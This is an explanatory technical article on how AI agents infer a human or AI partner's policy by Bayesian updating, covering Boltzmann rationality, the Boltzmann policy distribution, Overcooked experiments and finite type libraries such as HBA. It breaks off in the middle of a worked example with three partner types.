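# Bayesian inference over a collaborator's policy during interaction

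## Inferring a partner's policy from their actions

Bayesian inference over a collaborator's policy lets one agent, typically a robot or other AI system, learn during a shared task how its partner tends to act. People do something similar without the mathematics. For example, two cooks share a kitchen with a counter in the middle, and one always takes the longer way around it, perhaps because of a bad hip or habit. After a few trips, the other cook stops expecting him on the short side and starts using it herself. She treats his tendency as stable but something she can't observe directly, and revises her opinion of it with each trip.

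The formal version comes from game theory. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), Harsanyi considered games in 1967 in which each player holds beliefs about the others' possible "types". Robotics and AI researchers later applied the idea to ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with partners without training together or agreeing on anything beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes Bayesian updating as the dominant method among those that sort teammates into types.

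### The update rule

A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where both cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in the pot. An *action* is what an agent does in that state, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the task, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy*, written π, is any rule, good or bad, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s.

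Before the partner has done anything, the agent gives each candidate policy a probability P(π), the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a policy is the probability that it gives to the actions the partner then takes. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one yields the *posterior*, the probability of each policy in the light of those actions:

$$P(\pi \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \;\propto\; P(\pi)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

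The physics of the kitchen and the agent's own moves drop out of the formula because they have the same probability whichever policy the partner follows. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call this formula the product posterior. They let a policy depend on the whole history of play, not just the current state, and the formula stays the same.

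Suppose the second cook considers two policies her partner might have. Under "long", the partner takes the long way on 90% of trips, and under "short", on 20%. She gives "short" a prior of 0.8, so the odds of "long" against "short" start at 1 to 4. Each trip the long way multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After three such trips they are about 23 to 1, which gives "long" a posterior of 0.96.

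It is often easier to work with *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of two hypotheses' posterior probabilities, because multiplication then becomes addition. In natural logarithms the cook starts at −1.39. A long trip adds 1.50 and a short trip subtracts 2.08. If "long" is in fact true, nine trips in ten add and one in ten subtracts, so the average gain is about 1.15 per trip. This average is the *KL divergence* of the true distribution p from its rival q:

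$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two policies act alike in the states that the partner visits, and it governs how quickly the posterior sharpens.

### Boltzmann rationality and why it cannot learn a habit

The most common probabilistic model of human action in this literature does not, in its basic form, use the rule above at all. *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that people act randomly but favour what pays. The probability of a trajectory τ, a whole sequence of states and actions, grows exponentially with its return:

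$$p(\tau) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours high returns. At β = 0 every choice is equally probable, and as β grows without limit the person becomes perfectly rational. The model is attractive because it needs very little human data and can be applied to a new environment once the reward is specified.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, set out its weakness in three lines of algebra. The distribution over trajectories is the one that a single stochastic policy produces, the maximum-entropy policy π*. So the probability of a trajectory is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the terms π*(a | s), one for each step. To predict the action at time t, divide the probability of the history that includes the action by the probability of the history just before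 it. Every earlier factor cancels:

$$p(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t) = \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Given the current state, the partner's past actions don't help predict their next action. In Bayesian terms, the prior puts all its probability on one policy, so no evidence can change it.

The match between exponentiated returns and a single policy depends on whether the environment is deterministic. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that maximum-entropy control is equivalent to exact inference in deterministic environments, but only to variational inference, an approximation, in stochastic ones. The independence property holds in both cases, since any single policy that depends only on the current state has it.

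If each step in the kitchen reduces the reward by one unit and β is 1, the model gives the long way, which is two steps longer, a probability of about 12%. That probability is still 12% after the partner has taken the long way twenty times in a row. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. On the fifth day, the model still predicts route B with high probability.

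All this assumes that the agent knows the reward and β. If either is unknown, a Boltzmann model can learn during interaction, but it learns something other than the partner's habit. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) keeps the person's goal fixed and maintains a posterior over about ten values of β. When a walker swerves around a coffee spill that the model leaves out, low values of β become more probable and the predicted positions spread out, so a nearby quadcopter plans more cautiously. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a measure of confidence in the model rather than of the person's rationality. This is valuable for safety, but it does not recover the habit, because no value of β from zero upwards makes the long way more probable than the short way. Even after twenty long trips, the model can at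 most give the two routes equal probability.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also treats the goal as unknown. In its running example, a shopper in a grocery store may be heading for any of several items, and β may be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The robot starts with equal probabilities on all pairs of goal and β. Each time it observes the shopper move, it adds the log-probability of that movement under each pair to the pair's log-probability, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. It thereby learns both where she is going and how directly. If she takes a detour that none of the listed goals explains, the robot can still only lower its estimate of β.

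### Overcooked and its human data

Much of the evidence in this field comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version to make coordination hard, and described it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. At every step, a player moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. If both try to enter the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). A standard episode lasts 400 steps, which takes about a minute.

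Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play in pairs on five kitchen layouts. Each recording lasts about 1,200 steps, or three minutes.

| Layout | What it demands of the players | Recorded games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Keeping out of each other's way in a small space | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the jobs that suit each player's side | 17 |
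| Coordination Ring | Moving round a loop without blocking the partner | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | A joint plan, since neither player can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round | 15 |

That is less than four hours of play in total. Carroll and colleagues also discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, so the data exclude the weakest partners. A model built on the assumption that partners earn high returns would predict those partners least accurately.

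Carroll and colleagues split the recordings for each layout in two and trained a small neural network on each half by *behaviour cloning*, that is, training it to imitate recorded human actions. The agent's designers could use one network as their model of people. The other was the *human proxy*, which stood in for a person in simulated tests. The proxy's policy is fixed, whereas the researchers saw real players learn an AI partner's quirks within an episode and work around them.

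People in these kitchens differ in ways worth inferring. In Coordination Ring, agents trained only with copies of themselves usually expected traffic on a given stretch to run in one direction, and kept colliding with human partners until the human gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 people followed several different conventions on the same layout.

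Laidlaw and Dragan used the recordings to test Boltzmann rationality on three of the layouts, with the reward given. It predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The failure is partly an artefact of the data, because most recorded actions are "stay" and a model can score well by predicting that players will stand still. With those actions removed, Boltzmann rationality did better, but it still predicted actions less accurately than behaviour cloning and models that update on the individual player.

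A high score with a new partner in Overcooked is weak evidence that an agent has inferred anything about that partner. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated why agents trained separately fail when paired. They trained ten agents in the ordinary way, each with a copy of itself. They trained ten more, also with their own copies, but started their practice episodes from positions collected in mixed pairings. On the Forced Coordination layout, this raised the average score with an unfamiliar partner from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with their own copies. Much of the apparent failure to coordinate was therefore unfamiliarity with odd positions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and add that most layouts allow few alternative conventions. Their results are less decisive for Coordination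 Ring, where the modified agents scored 198 with strangers and 269 with their copies.

Researchers have continued to use the five layouts. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that both players see the whole kitchen, so any difficulty must come from the partner's behaviour rather than hidden information.

### Predicting, identifying and replying

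An agent may want to predict its partner's next action, identify the partner's policy, or choose a good reply. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

To predict the partner's next action, the agent averages the action probabilities under each hypothesized policy, weighted by that policy's posterior probability. The cook who has seen three long trips assigns probability 0.87 to a fourth. Albrecht and colleagues, extending a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, proved that such predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner sticks to one policy, the hypotheses include that policy, and every hypothesis starts with a positive prior.

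An agent can fail to identify its partner's policy from their actions. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who plays C as long as the agent plays C. If the agent plays D, the partner may switch to D permanently, with probability 0.1 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other. If the agent plays D once and the partner switches immediately, prior odds of 1 to 1 become 5 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis. The odds never change again, because both hypotheses now predict D with certainty. An agent that always plays C predicts its partner perfectly, but its odds stay even. It therefore cannot tell whether playing D carries a 10% or a 50% risk of a permanent switch, which it needs to know to decide whether D is worth trying.

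A good reply can therefore require more than accurate prediction, but it can also require much less than identifying the partner's policy, because many policies share a best response. The *best response* to a partner's policy is the policy that achieves the highest reward when paired with it. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a collection of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. A minimum coverage set is one that would lose this property if any policy were removed. An agent that can play every policy in such a set only needs to find out which one suits its partner. In the kitchen example, the first cook might leave the short side free because of a bad hip or an old habit, and the second cook doesn't need to know which.

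While the posterior is still spread over several policies, the agent has to account for all of them when it chooses an action. The planner that Albrecht and colleagues analyse looks ahead through the possible continuations of play, weights them by the posterior and by each hypothesis's action probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Because the look-ahead includes the agent's own later beliefs, an action's expected payoff includes the benefit of what it would reveal about the partner's policy.

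Experiments do not always separate predicting a partner's actions from responding to them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) measures what an agent has learned about its partner by how accurately it predicts the partner's next movement, which tests only prediction. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. With real people in Overcooked, an agent that predicted its partner scored higher on average than one that did not, and an agent whose choice of action depended explicitly on the prediction scored highest on all five layouts, though not every difference was statistically significant. When the agent expected the person to deliver a finished soup, it could fetch onions for the next pot instead of going for the same soup.

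An agent can learn only about policies to which its prior gives some weight, and researchers hold five views on which hypotheses to include. The first is that the posterior should range over all policies, with a prior that favours those with high expected return; the main example is Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD). The second is to use a finite list of types, each specifying a complete behaviour. The third is that the partner is also modelling the agent, so the hypotheses must include the partner's beliefs about the agent, as they do in the interactive POMDP, a planning model built for that purpose. The fourth, Bayesian theory of mind, is to infer the goals and beliefs that produce the policy. The fifth is to generate the hypotheses by machine learning, either by extracting them from recorded or simulated play or by having a language model write them.

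## A prior over all policies: the Boltzmann policy distribution

Under Boltzmann rationality, the commuter's four trips along the longer route A are unrelated slips. Laidlaw and Dragan think it more plausible that the four choices share a cause, such as a bias or muscle memory, that will still be present on the fifth day. They cite research in behavioural psychology which found that people are consistent over time, tending to repeat an action when they return to the same state and to act similarly in similar states. They call such consistent errors systematic suboptimality. To capture it, they assume that a person settles on a whole policy, errors included, and keeps to it.

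The probability of a policy grows exponentially with its expected return J(π):

$$p_{\mathrm{BPD}}(\pi) \;\propto\; \exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}, \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This formula defines the BPD. It resembles the Boltzmann formula for trajectories, but the exponent now contains the average return of a rule for acting, whereas before it contained the return of a single run. A policy of always taking route A gets less weight than a policy of always taking route B, but it gets some, so an agent that starts from this prior can learn the habit. The posterior-weighted average that predicts the next action is now an integral:

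$$p(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_{\mathrm{BPD}}(\pi \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; d\pi$$

Taking the average before the exponential also changes how much weight the model gives to lucky outcomes. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) independently derives the same density for planning, and contrasts it with methods that exponentiate the return of each possible outcome first and average afterwards. Suppose β is 1 and a person can take either a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that gives a reward of 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected return is 0.1, so the policy density gives it a probability of about 29%. If the exponential comes first, the rare win dominates the average and the gamble's probability rises to about 99%.

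### The base measure

There are infinitely many policies, so the density also needs a starting weight for each one, before its return counts. This starting weight is the *base measure*. Laidlaw and Dragan build it from Dirichlet distributions. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over ways of dividing probability among several options, here the actions available in a state. They use an independent one for each state:

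$$\mu(\pi) = \prod_{s} \mathrm{Dir}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s);\, \alpha, \ldots, \alpha\big)$$

The concentration α expresses how random people are within a state. When α is well below 1, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state. At α = 1, every distribution over actions is equally likely, and when α is large, most policies choose almost evenly among the actions. Setting α low therefore assumes that people are consistent, which makes each observed action more informative about the next. Laidlaw and Dragan use 0.2 for most of their experiments.

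### One state, two routes

Suppose there is only one state, a junction where a person chooses route A or route B every morning. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of taking A. Let B be the better route, by enough that β times the difference in return is 2. Expected return falls in proportion to p, so the exponential contributes a factor of e^(−2p). With α = 0.2, the base measure contributes the rest of the prior density, which is proportional to

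$$w(p) = e^{-2p}\; p^{-0.8}\,(1-p)^{-0.8}$$

The last two factors are large near 0 and near 1, so about two-thirds of the base measure lies on policies that take the same route at least 90% of the time.

Each time the person takes A, the agent multiplies the density by p. After n such mornings and none on B, the predicted chance of A is

$$P(A \mid n) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\, w(p)\, dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\, w(p)\, dp}$$

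The integrals of w, pw, p²w and p³w are about 4.838, 0.9786, 0.6905 and 0.5866. Dividing each integral after the first by the one before it gives predictions of 0.20, 0.71 and 0.85. The table compares these with the predictions of Boltzmann rationality and of two variants of the prior.

| Model | Before any observation | After A once | After A twice | After A four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
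| BPD, α = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| BPD, α = 1 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Base measure alone, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The last row leaves out the reward, so the agent starts out treating the routes as equally likely and learns the person's habit faster. An agent that knows A is the worse route is slower to believe that the person prefers A and quicker to believe that the person prefers B. For example, a single morning on B would lower the BPD's prediction for A from 0.20 to 0.07.

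As α approaches zero, only deterministic policies remain. The first prediction then falls to 0.12, the same as under Boltzmann rationality, but after one trip along A the agent is certain that the person will always take A. Tolpin considers only deterministic policies and shows that the first prediction matches Boltzmann rationality's for any single choice among a finite set of actions.

The policy density and the maximum-entropy policy can disagree when a person may return to the same state. In Tolpin's example, with β = 1, one action earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other earns nothing, and half the time it leads back to the same choice. A person committed to the second action never earns anything, so the policy density gives the first action a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73%. The maximum-entropy policy gives it only 55%, because someone who returns to the choice can choose differently,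 so taking the unrewarded action gives up less reward on average.

The base measure can also distort predictions. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the Boltzmann rule for actions from a set of axioms. Under the central axiom, an agent's relative preference between two actions doesn't depend on which other actions are available. Pitis is asking how an agent should choose, not how people do, and accepts that the axiom fails when actions are similar or redundant. Suppose that the modeller lists route A twice, once for each pavement, while the commuter stays the same. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of route A rises from 0.12 to 0.21. The BPD's first prediction rises from 0.20 to 0.36, because the base measure now puts two-thirds of its weight on A.

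With more than one state, the agent can also use an action in one place to predict an action elsewhere. This link comes from the return, since the base measure treats every state independently. In the Coordination Ring layout of Overcooked, a cook who goes clockwise at one corner and anticlockwise at the next makes no progress and earns little. Policies that keep to one direction earn more, so observing a clockwise step at the first corner makes a clockwise step at the second more probable. However, if two habits have no joint effect on the return, the exact BPD treats them as unrelated, even if they tend to go together in real people. The exact BPD therefore doesn't fully capture the psychological claim that people act similarly in similar states.

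### Approximating the distribution

In Overcooked, a policy has to specify action probabilities for every arrangement of players, onions, dishes and pots, so the agent cannot compute the integral directly. Laidlaw and Dragan replace the exact distribution with one that a neural network can sample from. The network takes the current state s and a latent vector z, a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and outputs the probability of each action:

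$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = f_\theta(s, z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)$$

Each z selects one policy. Because z stays the same throughout an episode, it can make the choices in different states depend on one another, for example by setting which way a cook circles the counter. Laidlaw and Dragan use a z made up of 1,000 numbers for Overcooked.

The next step is to train the network so that the policies it generates, whose distribution is written q, follow the BPD as closely as possible. The training minimises the KL divergence of q from the BPD. Written out, this is the same as maximising

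$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big] + \mathcal{H}(q)$$

The first term rewards policies that earn high returns, and the second, the entropy of q, rewards variety among them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can increase the first term, but the entropy is intractable to compute directly because policies are such complicated objects.

Laidlaw and Dragan get around this by rewriting the entropy as a constant minus the KL divergence of q from the normalised base measure. To estimate that divergence, they train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the two sources of policies apart. It learns to give high scores to policies from q and low scores to policies from the base measure. For a perfectly trained discriminator, the score of a policy is

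$$d(\pi) = \log \frac{q(\pi)}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(\pi)}$$

The average of this score over policies from q is exactly the required divergence. The first network therefore trains to maximise the average of βJ(π) − d(π), so that its policies earn high returns while remaining hard to distinguish from random ones.

The two networks train against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, and training is similarly unstable. The discriminator receives only ten states and actions from each policy. When Laidlaw and Dragan gave it more, it distinguished the policies too easily and training became unstable. The estimate of variety therefore depends on short samples of behaviour.

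Minimising the KL divergence in this direction penalises the network heavily for producing policies that are very improbable under the BPD, but much less for omitting plausible ones. The approximation can therefore miss some habits altogether, and an agent that relies on it will struggle to learn those habits from a partner who has them.

Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10, the lowest value at which the policies in the distribution still earned appreciable returns. The base measure gives far more weight to aimless policies than to competent ones, so the exponential has to be steep to compensate. With this β and a discount factor of 0.99, a soup delivered 100 steps into a game multiplies a policy's density by about e⁷³. That leaves little weight for a partner who hardly ever delivers a soup, and they accept that the BPD may predict very suboptimal people poorly.

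### Predicting the next action

Once the network is trained, the agent has to infer which latent vectors fit its partner. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. The first, *mean-field variational inference*, approximates the posterior over z by giving each number in the vector its own independent bell curve, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The agent adjusts these to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \log f_\theta(a_k \mid s_k, z)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\mu,\sigma}(z)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I_n)\big)$$

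The first term favours vectors that explain the observed actions, while the second keeps the estimate close to the prior. The agent starts from its estimate at the previous time step, so it needs only one small adjustment per step. It then samples vectors from the bell curves and averages the action probabilities they produce.

This method is slow and can't represent some kinds of uncertainty. If two quite different sets of vectors explain a partner's actions equally well, independent bell curves can't put a separate peak on each. They also can't represent cases where one number is probably high only if another is low.

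The second method predicts actions without calculating a posterior over z. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies from the approximate BPD, played one game with each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the current state and everything before it. The transformer is not given z, but it can still learn to update because the best possible predictor for games generated this way is the posterior average. To predict well late in a game, it has to use the early moves as evidence about which policy is playing.

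That guarantee applies only to a perfectly trained model on games from the BPD, not to recordings of real people. When Laidlaw and Dragan shortened the latent vector from 1,000 numbers to 100, variational inference predicted people less accurately, but the transformer did as well as before. They then searched directly for the 100-number vectors that best fitted the human data, and even these predicted less accurately than the transformer.

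An exact posterior average could not produce this result, because the probability it gives to a player's whole recording is a weighted average of the probabilities under the individual vectors and can't exceed the highest of them. Either the search missed the best vectors for each player, or the transformer wasn't computing this posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan don't know which, but they suggest that the transformer may simply be good at predicting behaviour unlike its training data. Its success with real players is therefore evidence that training on BPD games produces a good adaptive predictor, but weaker evidence that people's policies follow the BPD.

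### A test with simulated people

Laidlaw and Dragan first tested the method in a small grid. A simulated person repeatedly walks around an obstacle to an apple tree, picks an apple and carries it back to a basket. Each simulated person has a usual direction around the obstacle for the outward trip and another, possibly the same, for the return. A consistency value sets how often the person goes in the usual direction, from half the time, which makes the direction random, to every time.

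A latent vector of two numbers was enough here. After training, one number controlled the direction on the way to the tree and the other the direction on the way back, although nobody had specified these habits in advance. After one observation of a person going around the obstacle, the model predicted the same direction on later trips.

The models were compared on *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the action actually taken, so lower is better. The BPD did better than Boltzmann rationality at every level of consistency, even for people who chose their direction at random each time, and it did best for the most consistent people. The simulated walkers always went straight to the tree and straight back. The BPD learned to predict this, while Boltzmann rationality kept assigning some probability to their turning round halfway.

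The simulated people had the kind of fixed habit that the BPD represents, so this experiment tests whether the approximation and the updating work. It can't show whether real people have such habits.

### Predicting recorded play

Laidlaw and Dragan used the recordings of pairs playing Overcooked on the Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination layouts. At each step, the model predicted a player's next action from the game so far. They compared the BPD with Boltzmann rationality, a policy trained through self-play, and behaviour cloning on a separate set of recordings.

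On all three layouts, the self-play policy and Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The BPD came close to behaviour cloning with the transformer but did worse with variational inference. To show how the predictions change within a game, Laidlaw and Dragan found a state on each layout that a player returned to several times, taking the same poor action each time. The BPD came to predict that action, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different one.

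The BPD did this without any human data from these kitchens, which is its main attraction. Laidlaw and Dragan describe behaviour cloning as needing vastly more data, but the cloned models here learned from only six to eight games per layout, or about 20 minutes of play, which was half the recordings. Computing the BPD took 50 million simulated steps (500 rounds of training with 100,000 steps each). Using this extra computation in place of human data is worthwhile where a good simulator exists and recordings of people are hard to get.

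The prevalence of "stay" in the recordings is a more serious problem. To find out how much the reward contributed, Laidlaw and Dragan trained another transformer on games played by policies drawn from the base measure alone, which don't tend to earn reward. Over all actions, it rivalled both the BPD and behaviour cloning, largely because it kept predicting "stay". It predicted the other actions poorly. The BPD still predicted those well, with cross-entropy similar to behaviour cloning's but slightly lower accuracy (the share of actions for which its top guess was right). Only the comparison without "stay" therefore supports the BPD, and it shows that much of the BPD's success comes from the reward, not just from the ability to adapt.

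Another comparison relevant to the value of the prior used a randomly initialised network trained by behaviour cloning during the test game itself, with one update after every action. Like the BPD, this method uses no earlier human data and adapts to the individual. It generally predicted less accurately than the BPD, especially when it received the raw state instead of hand-designed features. A few minutes of one person's play are too little to learn from without some expectation of what people are trying to do.

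The transformer predicted people better with α = 0.2 than with α = 1 on all three layouts, as one would expect if individual players are fairly consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan used the same recordings for this comparison as for their others, so the result does not show that 0.2 would suit people in a different task.

Laidlaw and Dragan treated the two cooks as a single decision-maker and gave both the same latent vector in each game, which may have hurt the BPD's performance. The cooks in every simulated pair therefore shared the same habits, but two strangers recruited online may not. A cook who always goes clockwise is a good partner for another who does the same, but the prior contains few examples of how such a cook plays with someone who doesn't.

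### What the agent must know about the reward

In these experiments, the agent knew what the players were trying to achieve. This is reasonable in Overcooked, because the game displays a score. It is harder to justify for the commuter, who may take route A out of habit or because it passes a good bakery, in which case the modeller has the reward wrong. Both explanations predict route A tomorrow, but a helpful assistant would mention route B only if the commuter were acting out of habit. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest learning the reward from a little data in other environments, provided it takes a simple form. They point out that if the reward can be arbitrarily complicated, learning it is equivalent to imitation and no longer has the advantage of needing little data. They also expect the BPD to improve reward inference from behaviour, but leave this to future work.

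The agent needs to know the size of the rewards as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the BPD just as multiplying β by that number would. In the two-route example, dividing the rewards by five raises the first prediction for route A from 0.20 to 0.43.

Tolpin found that the scale of the rewards had a large practical effect in Triangle Tireworld, a planning problem in which a driver has to reach a destination without being stranded by a flat tyre. With the original rewards, the distribution over policies was so concentrated that training often settled on poor ones. Dividing the rewards by five raised the success rate from 47% to 57% on the smallest map and from 29% to 44% on the next one tested. Tolpin concludes that the method works best when the size of a reward expresses how strongly someone prefers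 one outcome to another, which a game's score may not do.

### Other models of consistent error

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, also tries to model consistent errors, but without a distribution over all policies. The model lets β vary from state to state, so a person can be careful in some places and careless in others. This is much easier to compute. But as long as β is not negative, the worse of two routes can't be the more probable one, so the model still can't predict that the commuter will take route A.

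*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on learning a task from a few demonstrations, comes closer to the BPD. It uses one Boltzmann distribution for the person's choice of strategy and another for the path they take to carry it out. A poor strategy then affects a whole series of actions, as a poor policy does in the BPD. The model can still treat a clumsy movement as a mistake in carrying out a good strategy.

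Laidlaw, Dragan and colleagues later built an assistant that helps people construct houses in Minecraft without being told the plan (*AssistanceZero*; Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025). They compared eight models of the human builder, though not the BPD. A model trained by reinforcement learning to approximate Boltzmann rationality had a cross-entropy of 12.23 on the actions of people building alone. A stronger planner that also maximised reward scored 6.85. Behaviour cloning, with only 18 recorded episodes from five people, scored 1.89. The reward-based models were also far more competent than real people, completing about 80% of the house after three minutes, compared with 25% for people.

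The cloned Minecraft model predicted people better when given the history of the episode than when given only the current state. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that such a model can implicitly represent a mixture of human policies, including players of different skill. If so, it uses early actions as evidence about the individual, much as the BPD's transformer does, but it is trained on data from people rather than on policies that a reward function makes probable.

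## A finite library of partner types

Most of the effort in using the BPD goes into approximating a distribution over infinitely many policies. An agent can avoid this by considering only a few complete behaviours, or types. Bayes' rule stays the same. If the library holds K types with prior probabilities w₁ to w_K, the integral that predicted the partner's next action becomes a sum:

$$p(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)\; w_k \prod_{i<t} \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{i<t} \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

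The prior can still favour high returns if each w_k is proportional to exp{βJ(π_k)}. For the junction in the previous section, a library might contain only two types, one that takes route A on 95% of mornings and one that takes it on 5%. Their prior probabilities are then 0.14 and 0.86. The predicted chance of route A is 0.18 at first, 0.73 after one morning on A and 0.94 after two. The BPD's predictions were 0.20, 0.71 and 0.85, so two types predict a commuter with a firm habit nearly as well as the whole continuum does. They work badly for a commuter who alternates, because the library's prediction would swing between 0.18 and 0.73 while the alternation lasted, whereas the BPD's would settle near one half.

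A finite library is coarse, but updating is exact and takes one multiplication per type for each observed action. The designer also knows every type in advance and can prepare a best response to each. Because each type specifies behaviour for the whole task, a few actions in one corner of the kitchen can change the agent's predictions for situations the pair has never been in. Albrecht and colleagues describe the method as concentrating on a small set of points in the infinite space of behaviours. Someone has to choose those points, and a later section covers the effects of a bad choice.

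### From Bayesian games to ad hoc teamwork

In Harsanyi's games, a type fixes a player's payoffs as well as their way of playing. Chance assigns the types with probabilities that everyone knows, but each player sees only their own type. Game theorists can then work out an equilibrium. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the approach was controversial at the time, mainly because it assumed that players know the true distribution of types from the start.

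A robot that meets a stranger has no such knowledge. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) formally challenged AI researchers to build an agent that works well with unknown teammates on tasks to which each of them can contribute. They compared the situation to strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training.

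Stone and colleagues propose a test that draws a competent team from a pool, removes one member at random and puts the agent in the gap. One agent is better than another if its teams score higher over many draws. Nobody may adjust the other members, so the test measures how well a single agent fits in. They suggest thinking of a capable agent as a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising the class. A library of types with prepared best responses is a direct way to build such a toolbox.

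### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, added states and time to Harsanyi's games. The result, a *stochastic Bayesian game*, specifies the states, the actions open to each player, their payoffs, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the possible types and a distribution that assigns them. Play repeats three steps until the game reaches a state that ends the task:

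1. The type distribution gives each player a type, which only that player sees.
2. Each player chooses an action, with probabilities that depend on their type and on everything that has happened so far.
3. Each player receives a payoff, and the game moves to its next state.

A partner with one fixed policy is the special case in which the distribution always assigns the same type. A type can depend on the whole history, so it can describe a partner who learns, holds grudges or copies the agent.

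The agent knows everything about this game except the partner's true types and their distribution. *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination* (HBA) replaces the true types with a list of types supplied by its designer, and the distribution with a posterior over that list, usually the product posterior from the first section. With several partners, HBA normally keeps a separate posterior for each and multiplies them, which assumes the partners' types are independent.

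HBA is the look-ahead planner from the first section, which takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Write H for the history, s for the current state, a for the agent's action, b for the partner's and θ for a type. The expected long-term payoff of a is

$$E(a \mid H) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid H) \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid H, \theta)\; Q(a, b \mid H)$$

$$Q(a, b \mid H) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, b)\Big[u(s, a, b) + \gamma \max_{a'} E(a' \mid H, a, b, s')\Big]$$

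The first line averages over types and over what each type would do. The second adds the payoff u of the pair of actions to the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, weighted by the probability T of reaching s′. That value is another E, for a history one step longer, so the calculation alternates between the two lines until the look-ahead ends.

### Three types and two observed actions

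Suppose an agent and its partner are cooks who divide the work into fetching onions and carrying dishes. In each round the agent picks a job, and the partner sees that choice before picking a job too. The agent starts by treating three partner types as equally probable. An onion specialist fetches onions in 80% of rounds and a dish specialist fetches them in 10%, whatever the agent does. A gap filler takes the job the agent didn't pick in 90% of rounds.

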